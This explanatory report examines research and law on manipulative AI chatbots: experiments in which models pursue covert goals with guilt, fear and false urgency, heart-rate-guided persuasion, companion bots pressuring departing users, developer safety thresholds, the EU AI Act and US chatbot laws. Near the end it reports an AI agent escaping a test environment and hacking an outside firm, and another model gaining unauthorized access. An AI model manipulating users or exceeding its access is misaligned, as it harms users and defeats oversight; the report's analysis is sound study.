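Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a much larger test on the company's model, Gemini 3 Pro. They recruited 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India to consider a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. Some talked to a chatbot with a covert goal, such as getting them to favor one of two investment funds. In one version, the researchers told the model to use specific manipulative tactics. In another, they mentioned no tactics and told it not to deceive anyone. A control group read cards that argued for one side.

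The researchers then had a language model look for eight tactics in the conversations about public policy: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning other people or groups, making people doubt their surroundings, making them doubt their own perceptions, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. At least one appeared in 30.3% of replies when the tested model had instructions to use them, and in 8.8% when it had only the covert goal.

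Both versions changed people's views on public policy more than the cards did. Their effects did not differ significantly, although one version used the tactics more than three times as often as the other. Explicit instructions to manipulate did increase some effects for the other two topics. For example, they made people considering supplements more likely to switch sides.

Appeals to guilt and fear were correlated with less change in people's views, while maligning others and making people doubt their surroundings were correlated with more. These correlations don't establish cause, since a chatbot may appeal to guilt because the person is already resisting.

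Sabour and colleagues' experiment measured bad choices but had no real stakes. In Akbulut and colleagues' study, participants could give up part of a bonus payment to act on their decision, but the study did not identify a worse choice. The researchers counted any change in the chatbot's direction as a stand-in for harm, although moving someone from a risky fund to a steady one may benefit them.

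### Persuasion guided by heart rate

A chatbot can also use information that people don't know they are giving. *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 24 people wearing virtual-reality headsets that measured heart rate and pupil size. Each person had four spoken conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against an opinion they held. In two of the conversations, the model received the measurements after every turn and was instructed to infer the person's state and adapt its tone without mentioning the signals. The researchers told participants about the sensing only halfway through the session.

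Before participants learned of the sensing, they rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 when it had the signals and 2.33 when it did not. After the researchers revealed the sensing, this difference shrank from 1.42 points to 0.33. Fatigue or familiarity may have contributed, because the reveal always came at the midpoint of the session. Across the whole session, people moved toward the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with the signals, compared with 12 of 46 without.

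It is unclear whether signals from people's bodies, such as heart rate and pupil changes, helped the chatbot persuade them. When the researchers removed the signals, they also removed the instruction to infer the person's state and adapt. With both, the model asked fewer questions and made more assertions, which may have been more persuasive regardless of the signals. The researchers could have checked this by keeping the instruction but giving the model somebody else's heart rate. The sample was also very small, and the study measured changes of opinion rather than bad decisions, so it is early evidence of a persuasive technique but not yet of harm.

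Even so, this practice is one of the closer parallels to subliminal advertising. Both involve a signal the person doesn't notice, though here the person sends it rather than receives it. Knowing about it may not help much. After the disclosure, one participant said, "I couldn't really tell what it was doing with it." Lawmakers could define this practice far more easily than manipulation in general, because the model either received the person's heart rate or did not. Wei and colleagues recommend that such systems log which signals the model received and when. An investigator could check that log.

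### Saying goodbye to a companion chatbot

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) tested how companion chatbots respond when a user tries to leave. Researchers had a language model play a user on apps including Character.ai, Talkie and PolyBuzz. After four exchanges, the simulated user said goodbye with a message such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers sorted the chatbots' manipulative replies into six types. Some hinted at a benefit to staying, which plays on the fear of missing out. Others implied that the chatbot would be hurt if the user left, or pressed the user to answer questions.

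A goodbye is a good moment to test for manipulation because the user has just said they want to leave. Researchers therefore don't have to decide what is good for the person, which Sabour and colleagues had to do. Outsiders can also run this test from an ordinary account. It would work even if a company trained its chatbot only to prolong conversations and the chatbot learned to make users feel guilty as a result.

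Two people coding the same reply might disagree about its label, since "Leaving already?" could be an attempt to make someone feel guilty or ordinary politeness. A simulated user can't show how a lonely person would feel on reading it. Staying another ten minutes on one evening is a small loss, but it could become a serious one if it happened every night.

### What would trigger a safeguard

AI developers have their own policies on when a model is too dangerous to release without extra protection. OpenAI used to include persuasion among the risks it tracked under its policy, but its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped it in April of that year. To be tracked, a risk now has to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means the death or serious injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI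 said that persuasion did not fit the criteria, and that many of its problems needed solutions "at a systemic or societal level". Fortune (2025) reported that some critics objected to the removal.

The decision makes sense under OpenAI's definition of severity, because persuasion rarely causes damage on that scale, and when it does, the damage usually builds up slowly. But consumers may still need protection, since no advertising law requires a practice to cause thousands of deaths before it can be restricted.

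OpenAI's other rules on persuasion mostly concern how people use its products. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists the Model Spec (the company's published rules for how its models should behave), investigations of influence operations, and restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying.

OpenAI's policy requires the company to have adequate safeguards before it releases a model that reaches the "High" level for a tracked risk. If a model reaches the "Critical" level, OpenAI needs them during development too. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for cyberattacks in a forthcoming model. The policy would not require OpenAI to do anything if it found that a new model was extraordinarily manipulative.

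OpenAI again addresses harmful manipulation in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to comply with Californian and European rules. The framework sets out three levels of danger each for cyberattacks, biological and similar weapons, and loss of control over a model, but none for manipulation, where OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory". The company thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. This view has some merit, because a laboratory test can't reveal that somebody is using a model to run a deceptive election campaign.

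In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a threshold for harmful manipulation. A representative told Axios that the company had developed new tests, including some with human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). Akbulut and colleagues' study expands on results that Google first published when it released Gemini 3 Pro.

The current version, in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), applies to a model that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations and could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm as a result. Google also sets an "alert threshold" to give warning before a model gets that far. A model that reaches it gets a closer assessment and a response plan. If a model reaches the full threshold, Google must develop safeguards, such as monitoring or user identity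 checks, and write a safety case, a documented argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal body must then approve the model before public release. Google also recommends stronger protection against theft of the model.

Google's threshold can trigger action, but a court could not easily apply it. The definition gives no number for "substantially" or for severe harm, and Google calls the threshold exploratory. Google can also consider whether other companies already offer similar models with weaker safeguards, so the same model might need stronger protection one year than the next.

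Google's policy on manipulation is also about misuse by outsiders, and OpenAI's monitoring is mainly useful against such misuse. Neither is designed for cases where a developer secretly instructs its own chatbot to favor a sponsor.

### Using a test score as a legal limit

A law banning any chatbot that used manipulative tactics in more than 10% of its replies would, on Akbulut and colleagues' figures, ban Gemini when it was instructed to manipulate (30.3%) but not when it was given only a covert goal (8.8%). Yet Gemini was about equally effective at changing people's views on the policies discussed in both cases. The law would also have to define when a tactic is wrong, since a doctor's accurate warning can be frightening too. And a seller could avoid all eight tactics but still describe competing books without enthusiasm, which seemed to work best in the bookshop.

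A limit based on effects would avoid arguments over labels, but a chatbot's score would depend heavily on the test. Gemini was most effective on investments and least effective on supplements, partly because the supplement cards it was compared with were unusually persuasive. Results in India also differed from those in Britain and the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. A company that designed its own test could probably find a version its chatbot would pass. A regulator could prescribe the scenarios, the comparison group and the number of participants, although companies might then train their models to behave well in those scenarios.

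Even a well-designed official test would have two gaps. Researchers cannot ethically cause people serious harm, so they have to measure small or imaginary losses and guess at larger ones. These experiments also lasted at most about an hour, so a chatbot could pass every one and still exploit trust it gained over many months. Only data from real use could show whether that happens, and companies hold most of it.

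Tests of manipulation cannot yet supply a numerical limit for a ban. A ban on a technique, like the bans on subliminal broadcasting, doesn't need one, but tests can help lawmakers choose which technique to ban. Sabour and colleagues' results suggest forbidding companies from giving a chatbot a hidden objective that conflicts with the user's interests, since adding a list of psychological tricks made little further difference. An investigator with access to a company's system could also adapt the study's method to test a particular product. The investigator would offer people choices that include an option known to be worse, and run the chatbot with and without the suspect instruction.

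## The European ban on manipulative AI

The European Union has banned some forms of manipulative AI since February 2025. The ban is in Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, and depends on harm rather than on a hidden objective. It covers AI systems that deploy "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" and have "the objective, or the effect of materially distorting" someone's behavior by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision". The ban applies only if the person makes a choice they would not otherwise have made, and that choice causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or to others.

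The EU bans subliminal advertising in broadcasting whether or not it causes harm, but Article 5 of the AI Act would let a company flash a brand name at its chatbot's users too briefly for them to notice, as long as nobody was likely to suffer significant harm.

### From subliminal messages to deception

The European Commission's 2021 proposal covered only subliminal techniques, and only when someone used them "in order to" distort behavior. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes how the ban then grew. The European Parliament's amendments added manipulative and deceptive techniques, and extended the ban to financial harm and harm suffered by groups. Another change extended it to systems that have the effect of distorting behavior, even if nobody had that objective. Most of the final wording was already in the April 2023 draft reproduced in Taylor Wessing's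 *AI Act* (2023), although that draft required harm to be "likely" rather than "reasonably likely".

The 2021 draft would not have applied to the bookshop's sales chatbot, because customers could see every word it wrote. The change from intent to effect is just as important for AI, because a company might train a chatbot only to increase sales and find that it has learned to make customers feel guilty. Under the 2021 draft, the company could have argued that it never meant to manipulate anybody.

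### What a regulator has to show

The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, issued in February 2025, set out four conditions for the ban to apply: an AI system, a forbidden technique, a material distortion of behavior and significant harm. A plausible causal link must connect the last three, and the Future of Privacy Forum counts this link as a fifth condition. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority to interpret the law.

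The requirement that an AI system be involved is easy to meet. The law applies to providers, which supply a system, and to deployers, which use one in their work. If a retailer secretly instructs another company's chatbot to push certain products, the retailer is the deployer. The European Commission also expects the provider to take feasible precautions against foreseeable misuse, such as technical safeguards and terms of use that forbid it. Releasing a system as open source doesn't exempt the provider from the ban. Laboratory research on manipulation is exempt, but a company could not use that exemption to test a more persuasive chatbot on its ordinary customers.

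The Commission defines subliminal techniques more broadly than psychologists do. Its examples include flashed text and barely audible speech, but also "misdirection", drawing attention to one thing so that people miss another. A technique can qualify as subliminal if people are unaware of the influence, "how it works, or its effects". Read literally, this test would cover a lot of ordinary advertising, since few people know how a jingle affects them.

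Manipulative techniques are designed to influence people in ways that undermine their free choice, typically by exploiting biases or personal vulnerabilities. The ban covers techniques that are "purposefully" manipulative, but no human has to intend the manipulation. In the Commission's view, it can be enough that a system learned the behavior from its training data or because its training rewarded it. Manipulation that is "merely incidental" is exempt if the provider has taken suitable precautions. Companies will probably use this exception often, because they can describe almost anything a model learned by itself as incidental.

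Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information. The Commission gives the example of a chatbot that imitates a relative's voice to run a scam. A chatbot's ordinary factual errors may not count as deceptive, particularly if the provider has warned users about them and doesn't intend the system for sensitive subjects such as health or elections. The Commission thinks that labelling a chatbot or a fake video reduces the risk of deception, but that some labelled systems may still distort people's behavior enough to break the ban.

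The test of material distortion comes from the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, the EU's main law against misleading and aggressive selling. The distortion has to substantially reduce someone's ability to make an informed decision. According to the European Commission, an informed decision requires knowing the options, their risks and benefits, and how the AI system may be affecting the choice. Regulators normally consider how an average member of the targeted group would react, but if a chatbot tailors its messages to one person, they can consider that person instead. This is sensible because the average member never sees those messages.

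According to the guidelines, a regulator has to show only that the technique can change people's behavior, not that it has done so. A court might disagree, because the statute's phrase "causing them to take a decision" seems to describe something that has already happened.

Significant harm can be physical, psychological or financial. The AI Act doesn't define "significant", so the Commission suggests considering how severe the harm is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and whether the harm is lasting or reversible. A bruise would normally be too minor. The causal link depends partly on what the provider could have foreseen and what it did to prevent the harm. If a user became depressed because of events in their own life that the provider could not have known about, the provider would not be responsible.

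The Commission's examples of legal AI systems include a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. Quitting may be unpleasant, but the health benefit outweighs the temporary discomfort. The FCC admonished a Texas radio station for what was apparently a similar use of subliminal techniques. Article 5, by contrast, permits the hidden method if the result is good for the person, so someone must decide what is good for people.

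### Age, disability and poverty

Article 5(1)(b) forbids AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to a person's age, disability or "specific social or economic situation". The ban applies even if the system uses no hidden or deceptive technique. A regulator also doesn't have to prove that the system impaired an informed decision, because people in these groups may already find it harder to make one. The system must still materially distort behavior in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

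The European Commission's examples include an AI toy that rewards a child with virtual praise for climbing furniture or handling sharp objects, and a system that targets older people with unnecessary insurance policies. Less harm may count as significant when the victim is a child, but the European ban still protects children much less than Quebec's law does. An honest AI-written advertisement for a cheap toy, aimed at six-year-olds, would break Quebec's ban but not the European one.

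The economic part covers people in extreme poverty and can include those with temporary problems, such as unemployment or heavy debts. The Commission leaves out loneliness because anyone can be lonely. A companion chatbot that exploited lonely users could still break Article 5(1)(a), but the regulator would have to prove that it used a forbidden technique and impaired the users' decisions.

### A shopping chatbot, a book and a loan

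Suppose a European bookshop secretly tells its chatbot to favor sponsored titles, as Salvi and colleagues did in their experiment, and a customer buys one for €7.

The chatbot is an AI system, and the bookshop is its deployer. The technique probably qualifies too, since the shop is hiding a sales instruction from people who think they are getting impartial help. Under the consumer law from which Article 5 borrows, the Court of Justice has held that even accurate information can mislead if a trader presents it in a way that distorts the customer's decision. Praising one book and attaching warnings to the others seems to do this, so the shop might not be able to defend itself by arguing that everything the chatbot wrote was true.

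Material distortion is more open to dispute, though the regulator would probably win this point. The shop would say that moving someone from one suitable book to another is a minor influence. The regulator could answer that customers did not know about the sponsorship, which was relevant to their choice, and that in the experiment the hidden instruction more than doubled the share who chose a sponsored book.

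But the case would probably fail because the harm is too small. The customer has lost €7 at most, and may well enjoy the book. The regulator could try adding up the losses, since a million customers who each lost €2 would together have lost €2 million. The European Commission counts the number of people affected as relevant, but also wrote that "individual effects should be always material and significant". Denmark's digital agency, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, explains the rule differently in its one-page summary *Forbudt brug af AI* ("Prohibited use of AI"), where the harm must be serious either for the individual or because it affects many people. The bookshop might break the law as the Danish agency describes it, but probably not as the Commission does. The Commission also wants the bans in Article 5 interpreted narrowly because they carry the law's highest fines, so the shop has the better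 argument.

Now suppose that a chatbot with the same kind of instruction is helping someone borrow €1,000 for a year, and that a credit union would charge 10% interest, or €100. The chatbot instead promotes a sponsored lender that charges 150%, or €1,500. The borrower pays €1,400 more than necessary, which could mean missing a rent payment. This is probably significant financial harm, and the company could easily have foreseen it from the interest rate. The regulator would still have to show that the chatbot caused the loss. If the credit union would have rejected the borrower, the chatbot did not deprive them of a cheaper loan, although they might have been better off not borrowing at all.

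If the chatbot promoted this loan specifically to people who had mentioned their debts, the company might also break Article 5(1)(b). The Commission's guidelines describe a similar case, in which an algorithm targets people in low-income areas who are in serious financial difficulty with advertisements for predatory financial products. That rule would be harder to apply if the chatbot recommended the loan to everybody.

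Because the secret instruction could be identical in both cases, an investigator who found it would know what the company had done but not whether it was illegal. A general shopping chatbot might apply one instruction to thousands of products, most of them harmless, and the regulator would have to look for the few that could cause serious harm.

### Objections to the ban

A company that could be fined 7% of its worldwide sales should be able to tell what the law forbids. The AI Act does not define "significant harm" or any of the three kinds of technique. The guidelines help but also add some uncertainty. For example, they extend the category of subliminal techniques to those that affect people's values and opinions, a criterion the Future of Privacy Forum calls "highly subjective".

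Supporters can reply that European consumer law has used similarly open-ended terms since 2005, and that courts have gradually clarified them. A precise list of forbidden tactics would also be easy to get around. This reply is reasonable in the long run, but courts can clarify a law only when someone brings a case.

The ban may also be too narrow to cover ordinary hidden influence, as the bookshop example suggests. The problem is worse in politics. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that profiling people for political targeting could affect them significantly without causing them significant harm. A chatbot that secretly favored one party might change many votes, yet it would be hard to identify a voter who had suffered physical, psychological or financial harm. The Commission allows regulators to consider wider harm to society, but it still expects significant effects on individuals.

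One defense of the high threshold is that Article 5 is meant for the worst practices and other laws can deal with the rest. This argument is fairly convincing for shopping, because EU consumer law doesn't require significant harm. It is less convincing for political opinions, which consumer law does not protect.

The final EU law covers persuasion with a hidden purpose as well as subliminal techniques, and there is good evidence that hiding a purpose can work. Other critics might object that the EU has revived the 1957 panic over subliminal advertising and banned a technique that hardly works. The Commission's guidelines lend this some support by warning of "dream-hacking and brain spyware", but the objection applied mainly to the 2021 draft, which covered only subliminal techniques. The final law also doesn't punish companies for subliminal flashes that influence nobody, because these cause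 no harm.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

National authorities are mainly responsible for enforcing Article 5, and they have been able to impose fines since August 2, 2025. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two. Authorities can investigate on their own initiative or after a complaint, which need not come from a victim.

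Each country chooses its own authorities to enforce the ban, and some have divided the work. According to an earlier post in the Future of Privacy Forum series, an Irish bill published in February 2026 would give parts of this work to the central bank, the workplace relations commission, the media regulator and the data protection commission. If an Irish chatbot secretly promoted loans, users might not know where to complain. The same post reports that, a year after the bans took effect, no authority had announced any action under Article 5.

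In May 2026, Italy's data protection authority issued a warning, citing the AI Act, to Myndoor, a startup whose software analyzed employees' workplace chat messages to infer how stressed they were, according to PPC Land's *Italy warns AI startup Slack stress detection plug-in may violate two EU laws*. The authority did not fine the company, and the case concerned monitoring people at work rather than persuading them.

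The Danish agency came closer with its first inspections for prohibited AI practices, which included the telemarketing industry. In September it announced that they were complete (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet*, 2026). Telemarketers have an obvious interest in persuasion, but the inspections are not clear evidence that anyone suspected manipulation of customers. The agency also enforces several other parts of Article 5, including the restrictions on systems that infer employees' emotions, and a call center might be tempted to use such systems.

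By early December 2026, no authority appeared to have fined anyone under Article 5(1)(a). As with the old broadcasting bans, the lack of fines could mean that companies obey the law or that nobody enforces it. It could also mean that regulators have found hidden selling but could not prove serious harm.

The EU's best-known AI investigation concerns developers' duty to assess and reduce the risks of powerful models, not manipulation. In October, the Commission's AI Office, which supervises the most powerful models, sent formal requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). An OpenAI agent had escaped from a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. The AI Office asked about security, external evaluation and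 how companies monitor the use of their models. Fines for breaching this duty can reach 3% of turnover or €15 million, which is lower than those for manipulation (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

The AI Office may become more important for chatbots. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that July amendments to the AI Act expanded the Office's enforcement role.

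### The ban on AI-made intimate images

The same amendments added two bans to Article 5 that work very differently from the ban on manipulation. Since December 2, 2026, the law has forbidden AI systems that create child sexual abuse material and AI systems that create realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. Jarovsky (2026) quotes the new provisions in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. The maximum fine is the same as for manipulation.

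These bans are defined by what a system produces, so the regulator does not have to show that the system distorted anybody's decision or that the person in a fake picture suffered significant harm. Lawmakers could reasonably assume harm, since there is hardly any innocent reason to make such a picture without consent. It would be much harder to defend assuming that all persuasive messages are harmful.

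Under the new bans, a provider breaks the law if it intends its system to make such images. It can also break the law if users can foreseeably and repeatedly make them without significant technical changes and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. A provider could therefore dispute whether its safeguards were reasonable. A business that uses someone else's system is liable only if it uses the system to make such images.

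Evidence is easier to collect about forbidden images than about paid recommendations, though. An investigator can ask a system for a forbidden image of a consenting volunteer and see whether it refuses. Asking a shopping chatbot for a recommendation reveals much less, because praise for a blender looks the same whether or not the manufacturer paid for it.

### Consumer law and advertising to minors

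The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive is a bigger problem for the bookshop than Article 5, because a regulator only has to show that a practice is likely to affect the average consumer's purchasing decision, without proving significant harm. Selling as effective as the hidden selling in the experiment would probably meet that test.

An annex to the directive also lists practices that are always unfair, including showing consumers search results without clearly disclosing paid advertisements or paid rankings. Nobody has to prove an effect or harm in each case. A court would have to decide whether a chatbot's recommendations are search results, but the bookshop's chatbot did search a catalog for each customer and put the sponsored books first. If they are, EU law already forbids hiding the sponsorship but not the selling itself, so a chatbot that disclosed the sponsorship could promote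 the books just as enthusiastically with much less legal risk.

The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, contains another ban, which resembles Quebec's. It forbids platforms to show minors advertisements based on profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to assess or predict things about someone. The ban applies when a platform is reasonably certain that the user is under 18, though platforms don't have to collect extra personal data to find out. No one has to prove that the advertisement did harm. The ban is narrower than Quebec's, which covers all advertising to children. A platform may still show a ten-year-old a toy commercial because the child is watching a video about toys.

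The Digital Services Act also bans "dark patterns", designs that mislead or pressure users, such as a cancel button made hard to find. But both rules apply to online platforms, which store user material and distribute it to the public. A chatbot that only answers the person talking to it may not qualify as a platform. The European Commission notes that Article 5 of the AI Act covers chatbots and other products from companies outside the Digital Services Act, but only when they cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to.

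A separate EU regulation on political advertising has applied since October 2025. It requires disclosure of political advertisements. Online, advertisers may target people only with personal data collected from them and with their explicit consent. They may not use profiles based on especially sensitive data or target anyone more than a year below the voting age. These rules would limit a campaign that bought personalized messages in a chatbot. They might not apply if the chatbot's owner made its answers favor a party simply because the owner preferred that party, since nobody would have bought an advertisement.

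The Commission has also planned a Digital Fairness Act to deal with dark patterns, addictive design and unfair personalization. Its program for 2026 scheduled the proposal for the last quarter. The European Parliament and national governments would then have to agree on the text. That took about three years for the AI Act, so the new law is unlikely to affect hidden selling by chatbots soon.

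## American chatbot laws and the free-speech limit

American states have mostly regulated companion chatbots, mainly to protect children. New York passed a companion chatbot law in 2025. California followed that October with SB 243, the first such law to include specific protections for minors, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*. Idaho, Nebraska, Oregon and Washington passed laws in 2026, according to MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026). States would have a harder time restricting what chatbots tell adults, because the First Amendment gives some protection to advertising and much more to political argument.

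### From disclosure to limits on manipulation

SB 243 took effect in January 2026. It covers any chatbot that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over several conversations, even if the company doesn't sell it as a companion. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, expect this definition to include some general-purpose chatbots. The law exempts customer-service bots, which might include the bookshop's chatbot.

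Under California's SB 243, a company must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. When the company knows that a user is a minor, it must always disclose this, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit content (California Legislature's *CA SB243*). A July 2025 draft would also have required companies to take reasonable steps to keep their chatbots from encouraging people to use them more and from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals, as a slot machine does (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243*), but the legislature dropped that clause.

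Washington and Oregon restored the idea in laws that take effect in January 2027. The Washington State Legislature's *ESHB 2225* requires reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques" that lead a chatbot to start or prolong an emotional relationship with a minor. IAPP's *A View From DC* gives examples, including imitating a romantic partner and asking for purchases "framed as necessary to maintain the relationship". Oregon's law has similar limits on simulated romance and emotional dependence, according to MultiState's *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation*.

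These rules forbid only techniques that exploit a relationship. A chatbot that told a 15-year-old it would be lonely unless they bought it a new outfit would clearly break Washington's law. One that quietly recommended a sponsor's sneakers might be legal, because a sales pitch doesn't have to create or prolong an emotional relationship.

### Adam's Law and advertising to minors

California's second law, SB 1119, is the most detailed. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 10, 2026. A year earlier he had vetoed a stricter bill, which would have kept children from any companion chatbot foreseeably capable of certain harmful conduct. He feared that the bill could amount to a complete ban on children using chatbots (DLA Piper, 2025). SB 1119 is known as Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI supported the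 law (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*).

Under the law, companies that let anyone under 18 use their companion chatbots must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbots from flattering minors excessively, expressing romantic interest, claiming to be conscious or discouraging breaks. Unless a parent changes these settings, a minor may use a company's companion chatbots for at most two hours a day, and the chatbots may not carry memories from one conversation into the next. Most of the requirements start on July 1, 2027, but the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) seems to repeal the older duties toward known minors six months earlier, which would leave a gap.

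The law also deals with how to separate children from everyone else, a problem that the FTC's staff could not solve in 1981. A company must either determine each user's age or apply the main protections for children to all users. If someone opens a chatbot through an app, their device's operating system will usually supply an age bracket. If they open it in a web browser, Eichen and Leong expect companies to follow regulations that the state's attorney general has proposed for social media. Those would allow a company to estimate a user's age from their face or check an identity document, but simply asking users their age would not be enough.

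The final version of the bill is much weaker on advertising than its April 2026 description by the Office of Assemblymember Buffy Wicks (2026), which listed "prohibitions on advertising." It forbids companies to target advertising at a minor using personal information from the minor's chats, but allows labelled advertisements based on age, approximate location, device or an interest in a product that the user has expressed in the current session. If a 14-year-old mentions needing running shoes, the company may show a shoe advertisement, but it may not choose a diet advertisement because the child complained about their weight last month. Quebec's law would forbid even the shoe advertisement if it were directed at a child under thirteen.

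The law also requires companies to take reasonable measures against advertising in the conversation that breaks these rules, but it exempts recommendations that the user explicitly requests. That exemption could matter a great deal, because the bookshop's customers had also asked for recommendations. A prosecutor could argue that a secretly sponsored recommendation is still an advertisement and therefore needs a label under a separate part of the law. But the law doesn't define "advertising", so a court might have to decide.

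Penalties can reach $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. Negligently showing illegally targeted advertisements to 100,000 children could therefore cost a company $500 million. A public prosecutor doesn't have to prove that any child was harmed, but a family that sues does. Financial harm must exceed $1,000 per child, so hardly any parent could sue over the price of a toy.

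It is unclear how much advertising of this kind young Californians see. The most extensive account is *The Persuasion Pipeline* (Kopp, 2026), a report by the Center for Digital Democracy, which campaigns for privacy and against exploitative marketing. The report describes a loop in which AI systems collect data about young people, predict what will persuade them, choose and write the ads, and use the results to improve later ads. It found that seven of nine companies were "confirmed or likely" to be putting ads in AI chats, using chats to target ads elsewhere, or both.

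That count doesn't show how many teenagers see such advertisements. It includes OpenAI, which said it would not show ads to users it believed to be under 18. Kopp is more convincing on how advertising can reach minors without anyone choosing to target them. If a company sets an advertising system only to maximize downloads of a game, and teenagers download it most, the system will learn to show teenagers the advertisement without knowing anyone's age. Kopp also points out that a system can infer what someone wants from what they have just typed, act on it and keep no record. Adam's Law requires companies to find out users' ages or treat everyone as a minor, but it still permits advertisements based on interests a teenager has just expressed.

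### The Federal Trade Commission

The FTC has so far studied companion chatbots but has not written rules for them. In September 2025 it ordered a group of companies to explain how they design and monitor these chatbots, especially for children and teenagers. It used a power that lets it demand information without accusing anyone of breaking the law. It also asked how the companies make money from conversations, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Launches Inquiry Into AI Chatbots Acting as Companions*.

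In 2026 the FTC planned to avoid new AI rules and focus on enforcing children's privacy law (Coyer, *FTC to Avoid AI Regs, Focus on Kids Privacy, Sparing Rulemaking*, 2026). That law requires parents' consent before a company collects personal data from children under thirteen, so it does little for teenagers. The FTC also subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in October, but over safety incidents (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). If it tried to ban chatbot advertising to children as unfair, it might run into the restriction Congress imposed after the 1978 proceeding.

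### The test for advertising and the test for politics

American courts apply different tests to commercial speech, which proposes a transaction, and to political speech. The test for commercial speech comes from *Central Hudson Gas & Electric v. Public Service Commission* (1980). New York had banned electric utilities from promoting electricity use because it wanted to save energy.

Under *Central Hudson*, the government may ban advertising that is misleading or concerns something unlawful. To restrict other advertising, it must show that it has a substantial interest, that the restriction directly advances that interest, and that the restriction is no more extensive than necessary. New York's ban failed only the last requirement. It directly advanced the state's substantial interest in saving energy, but it also covered advertisements for devices that would have used electricity more efficiently.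 The Supreme Court later relaxed this requirement, so a restriction needs only a reasonable fit with the state's interest and need not be the least restrictive one possible.

Laws that restrict political speech because of its content face a much stricter test. The government must have a compelling interest and must use the least restrictive means of serving it. Few laws pass, but in 1992 the Supreme Court upheld Tennessee's ban on campaigning within 100 feet of a polling place under this test, partly because of the long history of voter intimidation.

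The U.S. Supreme Court can also demand strong evidence, even for laws that protect children. In 2011 it struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors, because the studies showed at most a correlation between the games and aggression. In *Irwin Toy*, by contrast, Canada's Supreme Court let Quebec choose between conflicting studies. If American courts treat a chatbot's replies as fully protected speech, California may need better evidence to defend its limits on flattery and simulated romance than it needed to pass them.

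### Sorrell and marketing that works too well

*Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) is the biggest obstacle to a law against personalized persuasion. Pharmacies keep records of which doctors prescribe which drugs. Data companies bought these records, and drug companies used them to decide which doctors their sales representatives should visit and what to say. Vermont banned this use of the records without the doctor's consent but still let researchers use them. The state wanted to protect doctors' privacy and reduce prescriptions of expensive brand-name drugs.

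The Supreme Court struck down the law 6–3. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote for the majority that Vermont had singled out marketing, and drug companies in particular, for worse treatment. He thought the law would fail even under *Central Hudson*. Vermont's underlying objection was that the visits worked, and Kennedy replied that a state may not silence speech because it finds the speech "too persuasive". The three dissenters regarded the law as ordinary commercial regulation with only a small effect on speech.

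A state that banned personalized chatbot advertising because it sells more would be making much the same argument as Vermont. But the state could point out that chatbot users often know little about what they are buying, whereas Kennedy described doctors as experienced customers. The doctors also knew that their visitor worked for a drug company.

The ruling left more room for real privacy laws. Kennedy suggested that Vermont would have had a stronger case if it had allowed the sale or disclosure of the records in only a few justified circumstances, rather than allowing almost every use except marketing. Adam's Law is closer to that model. It forbids companies from selling information they gather from a child through a chatbot, or using it for purposes outside a short list, such as providing the service or protecting safety. Its advertising rule is part of this broader limit on children's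 data, which should help California defend it.

### A Nevada ruling on subliminal messages

One American court has ruled directly on whether free speech covers subliminal messages. In 1985 two young men in Nevada shot themselves after listening to an album by the heavy metal band Judas Priest. One died, and the other, James Vance, lived another three years. Their families sued the band and its record company, alleging that a song contained the hidden words "do it". In *Vance v. Judas Priest*, the defendants argued that the First Amendment protected the recording.

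Judge Jerry Carr Whitehead ruled before the Judas Priest trial that the First Amendment did not protect subliminal messages. He gave three reasons. Such messages do not serve the purposes of free speech, such as exchanging ideas and searching for truth, because listeners cannot consider or answer something they don't know they have heard. People also have a right to be free of speech they do not want. Finally, the listener's privacy outweighs the speaker's interest in sending a message secretly.

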